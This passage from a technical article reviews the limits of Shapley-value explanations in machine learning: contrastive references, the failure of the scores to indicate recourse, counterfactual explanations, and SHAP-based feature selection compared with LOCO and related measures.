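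Computing the scores separately also makes it possible to estimate their uncertainty. With 100 random references, the hour of day in the bicycle model had a mean score of −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. At the time, the standard SHAP software warned users who supplied more than 100 references.

### The regression tree, one foil at a time

Merrick and Taly's method can be applied to the two-feature regression tree, in which feature 1 guarantees the output of 1 for the input (1, 1) but has a SHAP score of zero. Two of the four possible references also have an output of 1, which leaves nothing to explain. The other two correspond to real contrastive questions. The table shows how much each feature changes the output when it joins first and when it joins second:

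| | Why 1 rather than −1/2? | Why 1 rather than 3/2? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Feature 1, joining first | 3/2 | −1/2 |
| Feature 1, joining second | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| **Score of feature 1** | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Feature 2, joining first | 2 | 0 |
| Feature 2, joining second | 0 | 0 |
| **Score of feature 2** | 1 | 0 |

Feature 1 has a SHAP score of zero, even though it helps explain why the output is not lower and fully explains why it is not higher. Leaving out the two references with an output of 1 doesn't help, because feature 1 still averages 0, while feature 2 averages 1/2. To show both answers, each feature needs a separate score for each foil.

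This answers the objection of Kumar and colleagues, but not the logical objection. With (0, 0) as the baseline, feature 2 still gets twice the Shapley value of feature 1, even though feature 2 is irrelevant by the critics' definition.

That definition, however, concerns a change to any other output, while the question here is about −1/2. Every input with x₂ = 1 has an output of 1 or 3/2, so feature 2 rules out −1/2 by itself, just as feature 1 does, and is therefore relevant to this question. The two features play equal logical roles here, but feature 2 gets a larger Shapley value because setting it first takes the output past 1, to 3/2.

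The nuSHAP paper, *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025), presents contrastive explanations, as formally defined, as a version of Miller's idea. This is accurate if the model has only two possible outputs. With more, these explanations show how to get some other output rather than the specific one the person had in mind. In the tree, the only formal contrastive explanation is {1}, but changing feature 1 alone gives 3/2, and reaching −1/2 requires changing both features. The definition could easily be adapted to specify the target output.

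Létoffé and colleagues give an example in which the decisive feature scores 0 even with a single reference. The model returns 1 if x₁ = 1, and otherwise twice the value of x₂. For the input (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0), feature 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 if it joins first and lowers it from 2 to 1 if it joins second. These effects average to 0, so feature 1 scores 0 and feature 2 scores 1. Because the cancellation is between the two orders, comparing scores across references would not always reveal it.

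Critics also complain that a single-baseline score ignores much of the model. If the input and the reference share a feature value, the calculation never uses any other value for that feature, so the model's behavior at other values could change without affecting the scores. This is a serious gap for someone who wants a guarantee, but holding shared features fixed is reasonable when asking how two particular cases differ.

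### Close comparisons

Lipton thought that a sensible contrastive question requires a fact and a foil with largely similar histories, because otherwise it is unclear where to begin. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to the choice of references. Comparing a refused applicant with all accepted applicants may set someone with a new account and no mortgage against long-standing customers who own homes. The paper instead uses similar applicants who were accepted, so the references differ from one applicant to the next.

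For a model with a few discrete outputs, a close enough foil also answers the logical objection. Suppose that the reference has a different output and differs from the input only in the features of one formal contrastive explanation. Features with the same value in both cases score zero, and these include every irrelevant feature. By definition, no smaller set of the differing features can change the prediction, so switching any one of them to the input's value restores the original output, and switching the rest adds nothing. Each is equally likely to be switched first, so they all get an equal, nonzero share of the difference. In the tree, (0, 1) is such a reference. With it, however, the method can explain only why the output was not 3/2, even to someone who expected −1/2.

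Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, go further and use one real, comparable case as the reference, much as estate agents value a house by comparing it with a similar one that sold recently. For one house near Seattle, the interventional version attributed −$97,000 to its 1,360 square feet of floor space, and the conditional version attributed −$316,000. Neither showed what size the house was being compared with. With one comparable house as the reference, their method attributed −$27,000 to having 430 fewer square feet and +$38,000 to having less traffic noise.

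A single reference makes the foil easy to understand, but it doesn't show how much the answer would vary with other references. Xu and colleagues argue that their method is robust to how the pairs are chosen, because floor space was worth about $190 per square foot on average whether they chose references at random or by similarity. But an average over 500 pairs doesn't show that one house would get the same explanation from two different references. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that unusual cases may have no suitable reference.

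*OperatorSHAP* (2026) computes Shapley values for neural networks that model physical processes, such as the flow of water through rock. It recommends a mean baseline for quantities like density, where the usual baseline of zero makes no sense. It also advises researchers to report the baseline with every explanation, because explanations with different baselines address different questions and need not be correlated. In its experiments, switching between a zero and a mean baseline had no meaningful effect on the reported faithfulness, so that measure gives little help in choosing between them.

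There is little evidence yet that contrastive references help people make decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. One version took its references from cases with particular model outputs, and another generated similar cases with a different outcome. None of the eight improved the participants' performance, although explanations made them more confident. But the participants had to judge whether a case was risky, not why it received one outcome rather than another, and the display was the same for every version. The study therefore gives reason to doubt that changing the reference alone improves decisions. It did not test whether people who ask a contrastive question get a better answer when they choose the alternative outcome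 themselves.

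## Do Shapley values tell a person what to change?

A Shapley value measures how far a feature moved a prediction from a reference value, not how the prediction would respond if the feature changed. The bank in the earlier example refused an applicant whose credit score was 510, ten points below the cut-off of 520. Her Shapley values were −30 for income, −60 for missed payments and 0 for years at her address. Missed payments have the largest Shapley value, but she cannot undo them. She could gain the ten points she needs by earning another five thousand a year, or by staying at the same address for two and a half more years, even though the Shapley value for years at her address is zero.

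### Attributions, counterfactuals and recourse

Two other kinds of explanation start from the change that a person wants. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017. Such an explanation is a nearby input for which the model gives a different, stated outcome. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, write the search for one as a minimisation:

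c* = argmin over c of ( loss(f(c), y) + λ × distance(c, x) )

Here x is the actual input, c is a candidate and y is the desired outcome. The first term penalises candidates whose output differs from y, the second penalises candidates far from x, and λ sets their relative weight.

A counterfactual may require a change that nobody can make. In 2019 Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu therefore restricted the search to features that the person can alter, which they called actionable recourse. The three kinds of explanation compare as follows:

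| | Takes in | Computes | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Model, input, reference distribution | Each feature's average marginal contribution | One number per feature |
| Counterfactual explanation | Model, input, desired outcome, measure of distance | The closest input with that outcome | Another input |
| Recourse | The same, plus what the person can change and at what cost | The cheapest feasible change | A set of changes |

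Only the last two take the desired outcome as an input. Suppose the distance is the sum of the changes in income (in thousands), missed payments and years at the address. The closest approved input for the applicant then has one fewer missed payment and a credit score of 540. A search for recourse excludes that option, and the closest remaining input has one thousand more in income and two more years at the address.

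### A positive score at the peak

In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a person has a positive score although any change would make her worse off. The model has one feature,

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

and X has a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of (X − 1)² is 2, so the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2 and a Shapley value of +2. She might notice that her x is above average and that it counts in her favour, and conclude that a higher x would help even more. But the output peaks at x = 1 and falls in both directions.

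The score doesn't indicate which way a person should change x. Two other people, at x = 0 and x = 2, both have an output of 1 and a score of 1, but the first should raise x and the second should lower it. With a single feature, the score is always the output minus the average output, so it contains no information about the slope.

When a model has several features, Shapley values don't fully tell a person what to change, even if they compare that person with someone who got a better outcome. Kumar and colleagues point out that a feature's Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, and the effect of switching only that feature to the other person's value is just one of them.

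### No better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves a general result of this kind for attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness, which is the efficiency axiom, means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get in its own function alone.

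Single-baseline and interventional Shapley values meet both conditions. So does integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a baseline to the input. The theorem doesn't cover conditional Shapley values when they break linearity, which can happen when features are correlated because these values may give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use.

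The theorem has two further conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the reference distribution includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour near the input, it contains models that behave this way there and consist of a few linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

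Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases near x. She may apply any rule to the scores. Let p be the rate at which her rule correctly identifies a rising model, in the worst case over all rising models, and let q be the same rate for falling models. Then

p + q ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves ½ + ½, and always answering "rising" achieves 1 + 0. No rule based on the scores has a better guarantee than a guess that ignores them. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as "the output responds to this feature" and "it does not".

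The proof works by bending the model outside the neighbourhood. For a simple case, let one feature be uniform between −1 and 1, let x = 0, and let the neighbourhood extend 0.2 in each direction. Consider two models:

f₁(z) = z − k × max(0, |z| − 0.2)

f₂(z) = −z − k × max(0, |z| − 0.2)

Inside the neighbourhood, f₁ rises and f₂ falls. Both are 0 at z = 0 and average −0.32k, so completeness gives both a score of 0.32k. With k = 3.125 the score is 1, and other values of k give any other score. A rule that uses only the score must give the same answer for both models. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because the output can depend on just one of them.

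This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study an average case. They take models of the form a·xⁿ − x for a fixed n of at least 2, draw a from a standard normal distribution, and explain the input x = 1. If the average of Xⁿ over the reference distribution lies between ½ and 1, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope for 25% to 50% of these models. Most of the models fall at x = 1, so always answering "falling" can do nearly as well as trusting the sign. If the reference distribution also has mean 0, it would be wrong at most 2.3 percentage points more often.

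### Trained networks, and a direct test

The same researchers then tested neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and explained 20 test cases. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the explanations could be used to predict if the output was higher on average above the original value or below it. A second task was to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as its gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

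The first task was harder on SHAP than necessary because its rule took a score above some threshold as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. The refused applicant's income scores −30 because it is below average, yet raising it would help her. The rule would fail even for a linear model, where anyone who knows the mean can recover the coefficient from the score. Bilodeau and colleagues chose this rule because published applications use scores this way. The experiment is good evidence against that practice, but weaker evidence that the scores contain no usable information. The theorem does not have this weakness, since it allows any rule.

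Their remedy is to run the model on changed inputs. The bank can enter an income of 45 thousand for the applicant and see a credit score of 520. To find out whether a model responds to a feature at all, one can try random values nearby. Suppose the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input, and the user wants to detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ. With n random trials there are no false alarms, and the chance of detecting the effect is at least

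1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give a 92% chance. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and ten features require roughly 20,000. For very small changes, the gradient alone is reliable.

### Why good advice has to jump

People with nearly identical data might expect nearly identical advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no attribution method can always provide recourse and also always be robust, meaning that its scores change continuously with the input. To provide recourse, the scores, read as a direction of movement, only have to point towards some input that the person can reach and that improves the outcome enough. If no such input exists, the scores can be anything.

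The conflict arises even for f(x) = x². Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. Above x = 0.75 only a move to the right achieves this, and below x = −0.75 only a move to the left does. In between, either direction works. To indicate a direction that works, the score must be positive above 0.75 and negative below −0.75. If it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it would give no direction even though both would work.

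Unlike Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, this one applies to every attribution method, complete or not, but it proves only that the problem arises for some models at some inputs. It also covers counterfactual explanations. For example, if a model rejects everyone inside a circle, two people on opposite sides of the centre get opposite advice, however close together they are.

Fokkema and colleagues also give a practical example in which software accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. One rejected picture would have been accepted if its background had been darker. SHAP gave every pixel nearly the same tiny negative score. Following those scores would mean darkening the whole picture, which would leave the contrast unchanged.

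When the two goals conflict, Fokkema and colleagues put recourse first. They also suggest giving people the whole set of directions that would work, which can change more smoothly than a single direction chosen from it. The goals don't conflict when the accepted inputs form a convex region, as they do for a linear classifier. Each rejected input then has a unique closest accepted input, which changes continuously as the rejected input changes.

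Advice can also change when the bank retrains its model, even if the person's data stay the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a full ranking of strongly correlated features cannot be both faithful to a single trained model and stable under retraining. Its example is a report that names income as the main reason for an adverse decision, when training with another random seed could have put a different feature first. The Shapley values correctly describe each model, so the instability does not come from an error in calculating them.

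### Do the top-ranked features change the outcome?

Even a score with no guarantee might pick out useful features in practice. Mothilal and colleagues tested this on three datasets: Adult-Income and LendingClub, with eight features each, and German-Credit, with twenty. They took the three top-ranked features according to SHAP and to LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input. Then they ran two programs that search for counterfactuals, with restrictions on what could change:

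- To measure necessity, they let only one top-ranked feature change and counted how often the search succeeded.
- To measure sufficiency, they fixed that feature, let all the others change, and measured how far the success rate fell.

On German-Credit, the necessity of each of the top three features was at most 50%, and often below 30%. Changing the other 17 features together changed the outcome almost every time. Sufficiency was near zero on German-Credit and Adult-Income, because the search could nearly always change the outcome while keeping the feature fixed. On LendingClub, SHAP ranked the loan grade first in 73% of cases and LIME in 98%. Changing the grade alone often changed the outcome, but borrowers cannot set it themselves, because the lender assigns it to indicate the risk of default.

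These figures make the rankings look worse than they are. A search that can change 17 features has far more options than a search that can change one. The researchers also asked for up to eight different counterfactuals per case, and changing a yes-or-no feature alone can produce only one. Within the top three, higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity. The rankings therefore contained some information about what would change the outcome, but a high rank did not mean changing the feature would be enough.

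The disagreement grew with the number of features. On German-Credit, SHAP scores had a correlation below 0.25 with how often DiCE, one of the programs, changed each feature. In a model with over 200 features that predicted hospital admission, SHAP ranked demographic features highest, while DiCE mostly changed features recorded at triage.

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, compared sets of features instead of single ones. They estimated how likely a set is to produce the original prediction when its values stay fixed and the other features' values come from a reference sample. For 50 cases from German-Credit and 25 emails from a spam dataset, they compared SHAP's top one to nine features with the best set of the same size found by their own method, LENS. The LENS sets had a higher estimated probability at every size. This was almost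 inevitable, because LENS searches all possible sets for the ones that do best on this measure. The comparison does show that the k features with the highest SHAP scores need not be the best set of k features, since a ranking doesn't account for how features work together.

### Shapley values computed from counterfactuals

Albini and colleagues combine the two approaches in Counterfactual SHAP, which computes Shapley values against similar cases with the desired outcome. They also add a direction to each score, which is upwards if those cases have a higher average value for the feature than the person's and downwards if they have a lower one.

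Suppose the approved applicants most similar to the refused one have, on average, an income of 48 thousand, three missed payments and six years at their address. Her scores are then −16 for income, 0 for missed payments and −4 for years at the address, with an upward direction for the first and last. This removes missed payments and leaves two features that could get her over the cut-off.

Albini and colleagues tested Counterfactual SHAP on simulated users, who changed only the few features that counted most against them, in the given directions, until the model's decision changed. They measured the size of a change by how many percentiles each feature moved. On two credit datasets and one about wine quality, Counterfactual SHAP led to smaller changes more often than Shapley values with standard references did. The researchers counted only how often each method did better, so the results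 do not show how much smaller the changes were. Part of the advantage may also come from the directions, which were fitted to each case for Counterfactual SHAP but were the same for everybody with the other methods.

The directions are averages too, and they can cancel out. Someone at the centre of the circle in Fokkema and colleagues' example has accepted neighbours on all sides. Their average position is the same as hers, so she gets no direction.

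*Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2021) lets the user's beliefs and preferences determine the reference cases. The user proposes several groups of cases with a different outcome, computes Shapley values against each, and keeps the group whose scores lead to the decision with the highest expected benefit. Watson adds this requirement, called rationality, to the four Shapley axioms and proves that only his scores satisfy all five.

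His example has two patients, Bert and Ernie, with identical medical data and a high predicted risk that their diabetes will progress. Bert won't give up carbohydrates, and Ernie won't give up fat. With references chosen to suit each man, Bert's scores are 95 for body mass index and 29 for blood pressure, and Ernie's are 43 and 67. These scores point Bert towards a low-fat diet, which is slightly better for losing weight, and Ernie towards a low-carbohydrate diet, which also lowers blood pressure.

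The example shows that people with the same data can need different explanations, but it doesn't show that the scores improve a decision. Given the benefits Watson assigns, each man is better off with his preferred diet whether or not his predicted risk falls, so no set of scores could have changed his choice.

### Many answers, and a world behind the inputs

Counterfactual explanations also have problems. There are usually many ways to reach the desired outcome, and the choice among them depends on how one measures distance. For the refused applicant, the closest feasible change was one thousand more in income and two more years at the address. If the bank recorded income in tens of thousands, the same calculation for the same model and applicant would give 4,800 more in income and about five more weeks at the address.

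Measuring changes in percentiles, as Albini and colleagues do, removes the dependence on units, but it assumes that the spread of values in the data shows how hard a change is for a particular person. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan criticised this assumption in a 2020 paper on the hidden assumptions behind counterfactual explanations. They also identified the assumption that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. *Local Stability of Rankings* (2026) looks for a broader set of minimal changes, including changes to several features at once, without first deciding how to measure the difficulty of a change. The user then has to choose from what may be a long list. In one of Watson's examples, 356 people count as relevant counterfactuals for a group of defendants, and he uses Shapley values to summarise them because there are too many to make sense of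 individually.

A more serious problem is that changing one thing in a person's life can change others, unlike editing a single input to a model. The applicant needs five thousand more in income. If she gets it by taking a job in another city, her years at the address drop to zero and her credit score falls from 510 to 500. Watson cites a proof by Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues that advice that ignores such side effects is guaranteed to work only if the changed features don't affect others.

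The side effects of a change can also create options. Watson and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice for a 23-year-old man whom a credit model had turned down. When they treated the features as independent, one option was to be 65 and own a home. When they assumed a causal model in which age and sex affect the other features, either being 24 or being a woman was enough. They required no minimum chance of success for these options, so the example illustrates the difference but doesn't test the advice. It also shows that a causal model doesn't by itself exclude changes that are impossible or absurd to recommend.

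Advice that changes the prediction may not change the real outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that both SHAP and counterfactual explanations can single out suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help the model correct other features. For example, a model that detects fever with a heat camera might subtract the effect of room temperature, which is unrelated to who is ill. A higher recorded room temperature could then change the prediction from "fever" to "no fever" without the patient being any less ill.

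## Do Shapley values show which features a model needs?

A high Shapley value does not show that a model needs a feature, because the feature may get credit for information that other features also carry. A bank's data scientists may want to know which columns they could stop collecting without making their model less accurate, a task called feature selection. A common shortcut is to train a model on all the columns, rank them by SHAP score and keep the highest-ranked ones. This often works, but the definition of the scores does not guarantee it.

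### A small set or a fair division

*SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) gives some practical reasons for feature selection. Clinicians have to choose among diagnostic tests that take time and money, and climate scientists want a short list of factors behind extreme weather. Usually, the user sets a number k and looks for the set of at most k features from which a model predicts best. The user can instead look for the smallest set from which a model predicts as well as it does from all the features.

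The answer to both versions is a set of features, while Shapley's formula returns one number per feature. One can connect the two by defining the value function v(S) as how well the features in S predict the outcome. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) calls this the feature selection game. The Shapley values of this game divide the full model's performance among the features. A feature gets credit for information that others could have supplied, even though a good selection would leave that feature out.

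Rankings by SHAP score usually use a different calculation, the mean absolute SHAP score across many individual predictions. This measures how much a feature moves the model's output, whether or not it makes the predictions more accurate. Suppose the outcome equals A, but an overfitted model predicts A + N, where N is independent noise with the same distribution as A. Both features have the same mean absolute SHAP score, even though the predictions would be perfect without N. If the value function is instead the reduction in squared error, with absent features set to their means, A scores +1 and N scores −1 (in units of A's variance).

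### Two copies of one column

Kumar and colleagues consider a model with features A, B and C, where C always has the same value as B. They show that the scores of A and B depend on whether C counts as a separate feature. Their formulas are for a single prediction, but also hold when the value function is explained variance, the share of the outcome's variance that the features can predict.

For a numerical illustration, let Y = A + B, where A and B are independent and have equal variance. A alone explains half the variance, and so do B, C, or B and C together. A explains all of it when combined with either copy. The marginal contributions are:

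| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B, A, C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| C, B, A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Shapley value** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A data scientist who drops every feature with a score below 0.3 keeps only A and loses half the explained variance. She could have dropped either B or C without losing any, because they are copies of each other. If she had removed C before computing the scores, A and B would have scored 1/2 each, and she would have kept both. Each copy's score falls as the number of copies rises, so ten identical columns would get 1/20 each.

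Keeping a fixed number of top features can also fail, either by keeping both copies of a feature or by dropping both. If A accounts for 20% of the variance and B for 80%, then B and its copy C score 0.4 each and A scores 0.2. The top two features are B and C, which explain 80% of the variance, while A and B would explain all of it. If A instead accounts for 45%, B for 35% and another independent feature, D, for 20%, then B and C score 0.175 each. The top two are then A and D, which explain 65%, while A and B would explain 80%.

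With interventional SHAP scores, the ranking depends on how the trained model uses the copies. If the model computes A + B, C scores zero and the two needed features rank highest. If it computes A + B/2 + C/2, it makes the same predictions for every real case, but B and C each have a mean absolute score half that of A.

### What the axioms require

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, trace such problems to the axioms that make Shapley values a fair division. They use abstract counterexamples to argue that these axioms can work against the goals of feature selection. They also examine the problem in simulations with several kinds of Shapley value, including SHAP and SAGE. SAGE divides up a model's predictive performance instead of a single prediction.

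Symmetry conflicts most clearly with feature selection because it requires two identical columns to get the same score. No cut-off can then keep one and drop the other, even though a good selection would keep only one.

The dummy axiom does little to stop redundant features from getting credit. In the example, C is not a dummy, because it improves the prediction whenever B is absent. It therefore gets credit even though the full model doesn't need it.

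Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the full model's performance, so someone has to get the credit for information that several features share. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, illustrate the result with a chain of three features. X₂ is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is X₂ plus noise, and the outcome Y is X₃ plus noise. X₁ and each noise term have variance 1. Once X₃ is known, the other two features add nothing, yet they have positive Shapley values. The table compares these with leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO), which is the performance a model loses when one feature is removed and the model is refitted on the rest:

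| | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 | 3 |
| LOCO | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values rank X₃ first, but in a small extension of the example, their ranking also fails to pick the best two features. Suppose that Y also includes an independent feature W with variance 1/2. W then scores 1/2, less than the 5/6 for X₂. The top two features, X₃ and X₂, together explain a variance of 3, while X₃ and W would explain 3.5.

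Additivity seems to do less harm. LOCO satisfies it too, along with symmetry and dummy, and violates only efficiency.

But LOCO doesn't solve the problem of copies either. It gives A a score of 1/2 and both copies a score of 0, because the model needs only one of them. Someone who drops every feature with a score of 0 loses both copies and half the explained variance, just as with the cut-off of 0.3. Avoiding this requires removing one feature at a time and recomputing the scores after each removal.

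### Averaging over poor models

In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) prefer LOCO to Shapley values. With squared prediction error as the measure of performance, a Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO scores, one for each submodel that the feature could join. They ask why anyone should care about most of these submodels, which predict badly. This question is serious because, with 20 features, half the weight falls on submodels that contain at most nine of the other 19 features, and a twentieth falls on the submodel with no features.

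They also find LOCO easier to interpret. A LOCO score is the increase in prediction error when the feature is left out, whereas they see no clear meaning in a Shapley value of 7.2. LOCO also takes less computation, because it requires only one additional model per feature. Accurate Shapley values of this kind can require refitting the model thousands of times.

Their other main criticism concerns correlation. Some researchers had recommended Shapley values as a remedy for correlated features, because they share credit among them. Verdinelli and Wasserman test this idea on a linear model,

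Y = βX₁ + γX₂ + … + γX_d + noise

in which every feature has variance 1. The scores of X₁ are:

| Coefficients | Features | LOCO | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| β ≠ 0, γ = 0 | Independent | β² | β² |
| β ≠ 0, γ = 0 | Identical | 0 | β²/d |
| β = 0, γ ≠ 0 | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| β = 0, γ ≠ 0 | Identical | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

(Verdinelli and Wasserman give the last score as γ²d². But all the features together explain only γ²(d − 1)², which d identical features must share equally.)

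In the second row, X₁ is the only feature in the formula for Y, but its LOCO score is zero and its Shapley value is close to zero if d is large. In the last row, X₁ is not in the formula, but its Shapley value can be large. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this effect correlation distortion and conclude that it affects both measures.

For feature selection, however, the LOCO scores in these rows are correct, because a model can drop X₁ without losing accuracy if another column is identical to it. Verdinelli and Wasserman acknowledge this, but they worry that users will take a zero to mean that the outcome does not depend on the feature. They therefore recommend a normalised LOCO, which divides the score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In a linear model, this gives the square of the feature's coefficient.

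Normalised LOCO is less useful for choosing which features to keep. Suppose that Y = X₁ + X₂, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.95. Dropping either feature leaves 0.0975 of Y's variance of 3.9 unexplained, or 2.5%. Ordinary LOCO gives each feature 0.0975, normalised LOCO gives each 1, and each Shapley value is 1.95. Only the ordinary LOCO score is small enough to show that the model can predict almost as well with one feature.

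Verdinelli and Wasserman also ran four simulations with 1,000 cases each, gradually increasing the correlation between features. In two of them, the Shapley value moved in the opposite direction from LOCO as the correlation grew. Normalised LOCO usually did better than the Shapley value at their goal of measuring dependence on a feature without the effect of correlation. A third measure, designed to remove that effect completely, was badly biased in one simulation because it relied on combinations of feature values that hardly ever occurred in the data.

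### Positive scores for features that add nothing

In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) propose replacing the Shapley axioms with a single requirement, the minimal axiom. Under this axiom, a feature's importance should be zero if and only if the feature adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features carry.

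Shapley values can give importance to a feature that a model doesn't need. In one example, two features have a correlation of 0.6 and the outcome is a multiple of the first, so the second isn't needed to predict it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees on 10,000 such cases, repeated this 100 times, and found that SAGE gave the second feature positive importance. More data would not help, because the exact score is also positive. The second feature explains 36% of the outcome's variance by itself (0.6²) and nothing once the first is known. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 18%, and the first feature's is 82%.

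This result applies to the conditional version of SAGE. The marginal (interventional) version satisfies the minimal axiom under standard assumptions, as do LOCO and permutation importance, which is the loss of accuracy when one column's values are shuffled. An ideal predictor ignores features that add nothing, and marginal SAGE gives no credit to features that the predictor ignores. A trained model only approximates the ideal one, so it may still use a redundant feature. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, which rules out two identical columns.

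Zheng and Raskutti's method, MinShap, takes the minimum of the marginal contributions instead of their average. In the chain, this gives 0, 0 and 1, the same scores as LOCO. MinShap assumes that a feature which adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. This assumption fails when features are informative only in combination. For example, an outcome might be 1 if exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, and 0 otherwise. The coins together determine the outcome, but neither helps to predict it alone, so MinShap gives both a score of zero. Shapley values give each coin half the credit, which is the better answer here.

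Zheng and Raskutti compared MinShap with three other selection methods on simulated data with 20 features and 3,000 cases. They used four different formulas for the outcome and ran each simulation 100 times. To measure stability, they divided the number of features that two runs both selected by the number that at least one of them selected:

| Formula | MinShap | LOCO | GCM | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
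| Linear terms with interactions | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Nonlinear | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Conditional interactions | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Logistic | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

GCM tests whether a feature and the outcome are still related after accounting for the other features, and the Lasso is a linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. LOCO tended to select too many features and GCM too few. The Lasso was stable but inaccurate for all formulas except the first. LOCO became about as stable as MinShap when Zheng and Raskutti ran it on many subsamples and kept only the features it selected in most of them, but this took much longer. The simulations did not include the common practice of ranking features by mean absolute SHAP score, so they do not show how much MinShap would improve on it.

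### When shared credit is the right answer

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that a redundant feature still carries information. If two medical tests always give the same result, LOCO gives both a score of zero, which could suggest that neither is informative about the disease. Shapley values give each a positive score, which is more useful to a doctor who may have only one of the tests available. Reyero Lobo and colleagues make a similar point about house prices. The number of rooms and the floor area carry overlapping information, and whether a measure should reduce their importance for that reason depends on its purpose.

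Shared credit can also help an auditor look for proxies of a sensitive trait. But Kumar and colleagues point out that the credit each feature gets depends on which columns the auditor includes, so two audits of the same model could produce different scores for that trait.

The other reply is that SHAP scores are a practical filter. The scores for all the features come from one trained model, and for tree-based models the software computes them quickly. The ranking doesn't need to be perfect, because one can retrain the model on the selected columns and measure its accuracy. In the example with two copies, this test would show that A alone explains only half the variance.

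### Benchmarks of SHAP-based selection

Recent comparisons have had mixed results. Trotskii, Farea and Emmert-Streib (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Feature Selection*, tested 14 methods on four datasets: two of text, one of mass-spectrometry data and one of radar signals. Selecting features by absolute SHAP score was competitive with the best methods, "but not under all conditions". No method was best on all four datasets, and selecting features did not always improve on using all of them.

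*Strategic inputs* (2025) compares ShapG, a feature-ranking method based on Shapley values, with permutation importance on ten datasets, keeping the top 80% of features under each ranking. On the five classification datasets, models still performed well with either method, and on Adult, performance stayed very close to that of the full model. On the five regression datasets, performance remained stable with permutation importance but was much more sensitive to the loss of features with ShapG. This is a poor result for ShapG, since only a fifth of the features had been removed.

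*Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) reports a better result with a much smaller selection. It uses several methods to pick the top 20% of features in nine datasets and trains a random forest on each selection. The Shapley-based ranking did particularly well, especially when the forest was trained on only the first few features. But the paper tests its own method, which computes exact Shapley values for one type of model, so the result may not hold for SHAP rankings in general.

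SHAP rankings sometimes differ little from simpler ones. *Feature selection strategies* (2024) compares a SHAP ranking with the importance scores built into Extra Trees, a method that combines many randomised decision trees. Both rankings have the same top three features in the same order. The next seven features are also the same but in a different order, so keeping the top ten would give the same selection with either ranking.

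A 2026 medical study, *Clinical characteristics of pyogenic liver abscess patients with multiple organ dysfunction syndrome*, also found close agreement. It used three standard selection methods to search for predictors of organ failure. The eight predictors with the highest mean absolute SHAP scores were exactly those that all three methods had chosen. However, the SHAP ranking covered only features that at least one of the methods had already selected, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

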